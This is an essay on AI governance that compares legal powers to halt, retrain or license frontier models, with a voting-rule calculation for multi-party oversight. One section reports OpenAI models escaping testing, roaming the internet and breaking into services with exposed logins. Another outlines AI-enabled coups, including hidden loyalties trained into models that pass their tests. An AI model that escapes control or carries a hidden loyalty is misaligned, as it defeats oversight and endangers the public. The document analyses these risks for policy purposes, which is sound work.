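| EU AI Act | The Commission, helped by its scientific panel | The Commission | A breach or a systemic risk | No set end | The EU courts |
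| Pentagon's exclusion of Claude | The Pentagon | The Defense Secretary | A written finding of supply-chain risk | No set end | Federal courts, which have disagreed |
| Order against Fable 5 | Amazon | The Commerce Secretary | Unpublished | No set end; lasted 18 days | Almost nobody |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers, licensed assessors or Commerce | The Commerce Secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk | Up to 45 days, then renewable 90-day terms | A hearing at Commerce, then a court |
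| California's proposal | Developers and licensed evaluators | An official not yet named | "Compelling" evidence of an imminent threat | Until the threat passes | A court, after the order takes effect |

In nearly every row, whoever gives the order also decides whether the evidence is good enough. The clearest alternative is Anthropic's draft bill, which would require the Commerce Department to convince a judge first.

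The table also makes power look more divided than it is. The Pentagon and the Commerce Department both acted against Anthropic within four months, using different statutes, but both answer to the president. The number of offices that can halt a model is therefore a poor measure of how concentrated that power is, unless those offices can refuse one another.

### Use against critics and rivals

An official who can halt one company's model can use that power to punish the company for its opinions or help its competitors. The Pentagon dispute is the best evidence that this happens, although only one of the two courts found retaliation. There is less evidence about the Fable order. A peer defended it in the House of Lords as an urgent response to a security flaw, made under the legislation available, with "no sinister or hidden agenda", according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial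 Intelligence* (2026). He may be right, but nobody outside the government can check while the evidence is secret.

Competitors can also start the process. Amazon, which reported the bypass, owns part of Anthropic but also develops its own models. Nothing suggests it acted in bad faith. But any large developer could probably find some flaw in a rival's safeguards, so officials should have government testers reproduce the findings before acting on such a report.

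Spreading the power over more statutes could make this problem worse. A government that dislikes a company can try procurement law, then export controls, then other laws, and the company must defeat every attempt. One statute with a short list of grounds for using the power might protect the company better, if it also prevents the government from using other laws to the same end. The FRONTIER Act is an attempt to do this for catastrophic risks.

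### One mistake that reaches everyone

When the Italian privacy regulator restricted ChatGPT in 2023, people in France could still use it. If the regulator was wrong, its mistake affected one country for four weeks. The Commerce Department's order made Fable 5 unavailable worldwide in one evening.

The damage from such a mistake grows as more people build on the same few models. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a sudden shutdown could disrupt work overnight and cause economic harm if officials trigger it too readily. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security adds that small companies are more likely to depend on the same frontier models, while large ones can pay for several. The June order is a mild example because Fable had been public for only three days and Anthropic's older models stayed online. Shutting down a model that had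 run inside hospital software for two years would be much worse.

A decision not to halt an AI system can be as mistaken as a decision to halt one, and can affect as many people. The risk of error is therefore a good reason to limit the scope and duration of orders, but a weaker reason to let many officials issue them.

### Who gains from licensing

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. Two months later, Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors, some employed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, made a fuller case in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper identifies three difficulties with leaving frontier models to ordinary law: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse once a model is in use, and abilities spread quickly if somebody publishes or steals the weights. It recommends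 safety standards, a duty to report to regulators, and enforcement, possibly by requiring a licence to deploy or even develop a frontier model. It also acknowledges that large companies might capture the regulator.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, replied the same month in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He argued that a model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer, so no developer can guarantee that nobody will use it to do harm. Requiring such a guarantee would in practice limit full access to a few approved companies and to governments strong enough to take the models from them, while everyone else would get a restricted service. If models became as powerful as the supporters of licensing feared, this would create the kind of power that ambitious people fight over. Howard wanted governments to regulate harmful uses and leave development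 open, so that the many people with good intentions could build defences.

Events in 2026 give some support to both sides. Howard's worry about privileged access looks reasonable now that about 100 institutions approved by the US government can use Mythos 5 and the public can't. Anthropic found that a Chinese model could spot the same software flaws as Fable, which suggests that restricting one developer may achieve little. But a law on harmful uses would have done nothing about the attack on Hugging Face, which began in OpenAI's own tests. Anderljung and his co-authors wanted regulators to see that stage.

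China has approved a long list of services, which is weak evidence against the fear that licensing leaves only a handful of suppliers. Its experience also supports Howard's wider concern about what governments do with a licensing power.

More recent proposals try to oversee large developers without making newcomers wait for permission. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown's CSET and sat on OpenAI's board, told Axios that neither industry nor government should have full control. She wants a technically capable agency to assess the best models inside each company regularly, perhaps every quarter. She argues that if models needed approval before release, there would be constant commercial pressure to approve them quickly. Gary McGraw, a security researcher quoted in The Indian Express's *AI kill switch* (2026), would require companies to disclose their training data, architecture and tests rather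 than restrict what they may build.

The American bills use thresholds for computing power or revenue to exempt small developers, which answers much of the objection about incumbents. But a growing company that crosses a threshold must hire a licensed assessor, and if assessors are scarce, the largest developers may already have booked them.

### From control over models to control over a country

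The most serious version of the worry concerns political power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this risk in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published in April 2025 by Forethought, a research institute. Davidson also discusses it at length in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

A coup needs many people, including soldiers to seize buildings and officials to run the country afterwards, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, for instance, a coup in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems could do the work of these soldiers and officials, a leader would no longer need their consent.

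The paper describes three ways this could happen. First, a head of state could openly replace staff and troops with AI systems that obey only him. Second, someone at a developer could train a hidden loyalty into a model that passes its tests and then spreads through the government and the army. Because developers increasingly use AI to build its successors, the hidden loyalty might carry over to later models. Third, a small group could have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) illustrates the third way with an executive and a few trusted researchers who get unrestricted use of their company's next model.

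Legal powers over AI could help a plotter in several ways. An official who can order retraining can remove a model's safeguards against breaking the law. An official who can shut down competing models can give an ally sole access to the best one. Anyone who can block a halt order can remove an easy way to stop the plot.

No AI system of 2026 can occupy a city, and armies will need human soldiers for years. This is one reply to the paper, but the paper is about future systems, and a government may settle who controls them long before they can occupy a city. Another reply is that courts, opposition parties and rival companies would also have capable AI. This seems to me the best reply where it applies, and it supports keeping several developers in business, which the paper also favours.

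An attempted coup might make it easier for a misaligned AI to take power. The plotter would have to give AI systems enormous authority while keeping the plot secret from most people, so hardly anyone would be left to supervise the systems. This risk counts against having a single, tightly guarded AI project, which some people who worry about AI escaping human control think would be safer, even at some risk of a coup.

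Concentrating power doesn't by itself establish that a catastrophe will follow. Under the test in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, anyone who predicts one should explain why the means of correction would fail. Davidson and his co-authors do this for the army, arguing that the soldiers who might have refused orders are no longer needed. It is less clear why judges, other developers and foreign governments would all fail at the same time.

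Their remedies include training models to refuse to help with a coup, outside audits for hidden loyalties, and buying military AI from several suppliers. These mostly concern who can change or use a model, and much less who can switch it off. The power to order retraining needs tighter control than the power to halt, because a retrained model can keep working for whoever retrained it, while a halted one is of no use to anyone. Most of the American debate, however, has been about halting.

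### What happens when nobody is in charge

In *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, the campaign group ControlAI argues for more central authority. It points out that a developer who notices a serious problem in another company's system might need hours or days to find the right people and persuade them to shut it down. Governments have no infrastructure for stopping several companies at once.

The Hugging Face attack fits this description. The Office of Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) says that OpenAI's models roamed the internet for four days, targeted a customer of another AI company and used exposed logins to get into at least four public services. Each victim could see only its own part of the attack. A central office that received all their reports might have recognised sooner that the attacks had a single source, but only if the victims had known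 to report to it.

The UK's AI Security Institute can find dangers in an AI model but has no power to delay its launch. It tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their launch. A peer said in the Lords that it had found ways around the safeguards, including weaknesses that could let someone extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic went ahead with the release anyway. The peer wanted the institute to have a statutory power to delay launches. The minister neither confirmed nor denied the findings and said the government preferred to regulate AI through each sector's existing regulators. Testers find some weakness in nearly every model, so this doesn't show that the launch was wrong, but no British body could have stopped it if it was.

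Leaving the decision to developers also gives them a conflict of interest. Connor Leahy of ControlAI told Axios that "you have to separate the referee from the team players". McGraw doubts that evaluators working inside the companies would solve this, and compares them to cult members reporting on their own cult. OpenAI, for example, ended its autumn pause on its own judgement, though it also paused faster than any official could have ordered it to.

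Companies may also look for the weakest regulator. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act, though he withdrew the remark within days. When California's attorney general let OpenAI reorganise in 2025, he announced its promise to stay in the state as a concession he had won, so he evidently thought it might leave. A company can escape a rule that applies only where it trains its models by training them elsewhere, but moving its offices won't exempt it from the EU's rules, which apply to anyone who sells there.

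Spreading out the power to halt AI does most harm when each developer can take an irreversible step alone. As Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI told Axios, "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market." Suppose ten companies could each publish the weights of a dangerous model, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one publishes it is about 40%.

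All of this supports giving someone the authority to act. It doesn't show that only one person should have that authority, and it offers no protection if that person is the source of the risk.

### When a foreign government holds the switch

The June order made British politicians realise that an official in Washington could halt services in Britain without consulting anyone there. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that the British government lobbied for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". British lawmakers said hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable 5 when it went offline, according to Maldonado. Few of them can have depended on it after three days, and the debate was mostly about the next order.

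An MP had anticipated the problem in March. In a Commons debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Technology Sovereignty* (2026), the MP asked whether the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic would lead Palantir, a US defence contractor that reportedly builds Anthropic's models into its products, to break British workflows. In the Lords on 16 June, Baroness Kidron said the White House had gone from having no AI regulation to "100% control". She asked whether reliance on American companies in health, education and security was a critical vulnerability. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reports that the minister, Baroness Lloyd, didn't directly answer the point about national security.

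The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was blunter in July, warning in *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for critical technologies. Its chair, Chi Onwurah, said the country risked being cut off at the whim of its partners. Researchers gave MPs the same warning that week, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). The committee was concerned about more than one company, and Computer Weekly reports that it also mentioned the restricted release of OpenAI's latest models.

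Ministers want Britain to become indispensable in parts of the supply chain, especially chips, so that other countries have a reason not to cut it off. They have announced £1.1 billion for AI hardware. Onwurah doubts that this leverage will be enough. It would also be slow to build and awkward to use in an emergency where a company has ninety minutes to comply. Lord Tarassenko, who advises the Alan Turing Institute, told the Lords that the institute could lead a team to train a British model for millions of pounds instead of billions of dollars. Such a model might handle routine hospital work, but at that price it's unlikely to match the systems Britain lost in June.

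A cheaper precaution is to keep an open-weight model on British servers as a backup. No foreign official could switch it off, but for the same reason, nobody could recall the model if it turned out to be dangerous. Maldonado expects many foreign buyers to conclude that they need such a backup, and calls the June order a gift to Chinese developers of open-weight models. Buying from two American companies would help if Washington acted against only one of them. Sharinee Jagtiani of the German Marshall Fund recommends "managed interdependence", which accepts that countries will keep relying on each other but tries to make them more resilient.

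The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026). A month later, it proposed a clause in its cybersecurity bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). The clause might help Britain notice a danger, but companies in the United States would keep technical control. Britain also couldn't restore a model that the US government had switched off.

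Foreign users are in a weaker position than Americans because they can't vote for the officials who make these decisions. Congress could require the Commerce Secretary to consider exemptions for allies before issuing a worldwide order. But exempting an ally such as Britain would probably require checking every user's nationality or location, which Anthropic couldn't do in June.

### Lessons from aircraft, food and wartime telephones

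When the second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the model the next day, the EU a day later, and the United States the day after that. The FAA had let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the aircraft. Having several regulators that could each act alone helped in this case, because those further from the manufacturer moved first.

A hosted model is like an aircraft type because one design flaw affects every copy. But each country controls its own airspace, while an AI agent can attack British computers from a server in Texas. Airlines also had other aircraft to fly when one type was grounded, and a grounded aircraft can't copy itself, as an AI system might.

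American aviation law also shows how quickly a review can work. If the FAA suspends an airline's operating certificate in an emergency, the airline has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether an emergency exists. The board must answer within five days and decide the whole appeal within sixty. It can do this because it employs people who understand aircraft. An equivalent for AI would need its own technical staff, who are hard to find.

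Food law relies more on persuasion. Since 2011 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to order a food recall if there is a reasonable probability that the product is contaminated or mislabelled and will cause serious harm or death. It must first give the company a chance to recall the product voluntarily, and must offer a hearing within two days of an order to stop distribution. Only the head of the agency can order the recall itself. The FDA did not order a food recall until 2018, because companies nearly always act when asked. It can't order recalls of most prescription drugs, so it has to rely on requests, publicity and the threat of going to court.

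The US government's request that OpenAI release GPT-5.6 in stages worked in much the same way. But a food recall normally removes particular batches, named in a public notice, and leaves competing products on the shelves, while withdrawing a model can remove a tool that thousands of other products depend on. The comparison with food is closer for open-weight models, because their producers also have to hope that people will stop using what they already have.

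The president's wartime power over communications is the most concentrated of these precedents. In July 1918, with authority from Congress, Woodrow Wilson took over the country's telephone and telegraph companies. He returned them a year later, more than eight months after the fighting ended. When South Dakota challenged the government's control of telephone rates, the Supreme Court held that judges could not review whether the takeover was necessary. The Communications Act of 1934 still gives presidents a similar power in some emergencies.

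People get information through chatbots, as they do through the telephone network, so whoever controls either one can affect what the public learns. But a government that took over a chatbot could also retrain it, changing millions of answers without shutting it down, whereas the government that took over the telephone network in 1918 couldn't change what callers said to each other.

### Would the proposed safeguards work?

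The Atlantic Council proposes separating the finding from the order, which would make it harder to start a case without technical evidence. However, CAISI and the export-control bureau both belong to the Commerce Department, so the same secretary could pressure both. The separation would be more convincing if the testers were as independent as the aviation safety board. The Council also recommends that the thresholds for a review not depend on what companies volunteer, so that developers keep sharing information with the testers. The testers would then need their own access to the models.

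Officials who bear the burden of proof have to say what they believe and why. The food standard, a reasonable probability of serious harm, looks about right for a first order to take a model offline. It lets officials act before anyone is hurt, but not on suspicion alone. They should need stronger evidence to keep the model offline, because by then they have had time to look for it.

The weakness of an expiry date is that the order can be renewed. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979, because signing an extension is easier than explaining why the danger has passed. An expiry date therefore works best if someone other than the official who issued the order has to approve the extension.

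Publishing the government's reasons helps other companies avoid the same mistake and makes it easier to notice when officials treat similar companies differently. But publishing the details of a bypass could teach criminals to use it. The government could publish a summary immediately and the technical evidence after the flaw is fixed, as the software industry does with security flaws. This is probably the easiest safeguard to adopt, and it would have improved the June case the most.

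Courts are slow and often defer to the government, but much of the value of their review comes from making the government produce its evidence. In the Pentagon case, the public learned through this process how little analysis supported the designation. Officials who expect a judge to review their evidence are also more likely to assemble it before acting.

### Requiring several parties to agree

In 2024 a group of researchers proposed requiring several parties to approve risky training runs before they begin, Slashdot reported. Any one party could then block a run, but if halting a model also required several parties to agree, any one of them could keep it running.

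A simple calculation shows how much the voting rule matters. Suppose three independent bodies examine a model, and each has a 10% chance of wanting to halt a safe model and a 20% chance of missing a dangerous one.

| Rule | Chance of halting a safe model | Chance of missing a dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides | 10% | 20% |
| Any of the three can halt | 27% | 1% |
| Two of the three must agree | 3% | 10% |
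| All three must agree | 0.1% | 49% |

Requiring two votes out of three reduces both wrongful halts and missed dangerous models. Requiring unanimity almost eliminates wrongful halts but misses nearly half of the dangerous models. Real bodies would do worse than this because their mistakes wouldn't be independent. If all three rely on the developer's own tests, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and if one president appoints all three, they may give way to the same pressure.

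Waiting for a second vote also takes time, so the rules could let any one of the bodies halt a model for a few days and require two votes for a longer halt. This would lead to more mistaken halts, but each would be brief, and no single official could keep a model offline. An order to retrain should probably require two votes from the start, because retraining can do lasting harm without anyone noticing.

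### An international power to stop training

The most centralised design would give an international body the power to stop the training of advanced models. ControlAI suggests an international kill switch for emergencies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligent AI built with current methods would probably kill everyone, went further in November 2025 by drafting an international agreement. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The coalition would also track AI chips, monitor how their owners use them and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. People could keep using existing models.

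The main argument for this design is that national halts have limited value if another country carries on. The design would also remove the excuse that a careful developer will lose to a careless one, and it would partly address the worry about coups, since nobody could lawfully build a model far ahead of everyone else's.

The ban would have major drawbacks. If MIRI is wrong about the danger, the world would give up years of medical and scientific progress, and no country would be running the experiment that might reveal the mistake. Enforcing the ban would mean watching computer owners and researchers closely, and a government could use the same surveillance against its critics. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, who also worked on the draft agreement, had found that controls inside chips are far from ready, so inspectors would have to rely mainly on access to data centres.

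Nuclear inspections offer a less centralised model. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect a country's facilities and report violations, but it must leave enforcement to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. This limits the inspectors' power. Under a similar arrangement for AI, however, the United States and China, which have the leading AI developers, could each veto action against themselves. MIRI's draft would face a similar problem, because the coalition could hardly enforce the ban against one of the two countries leading it.
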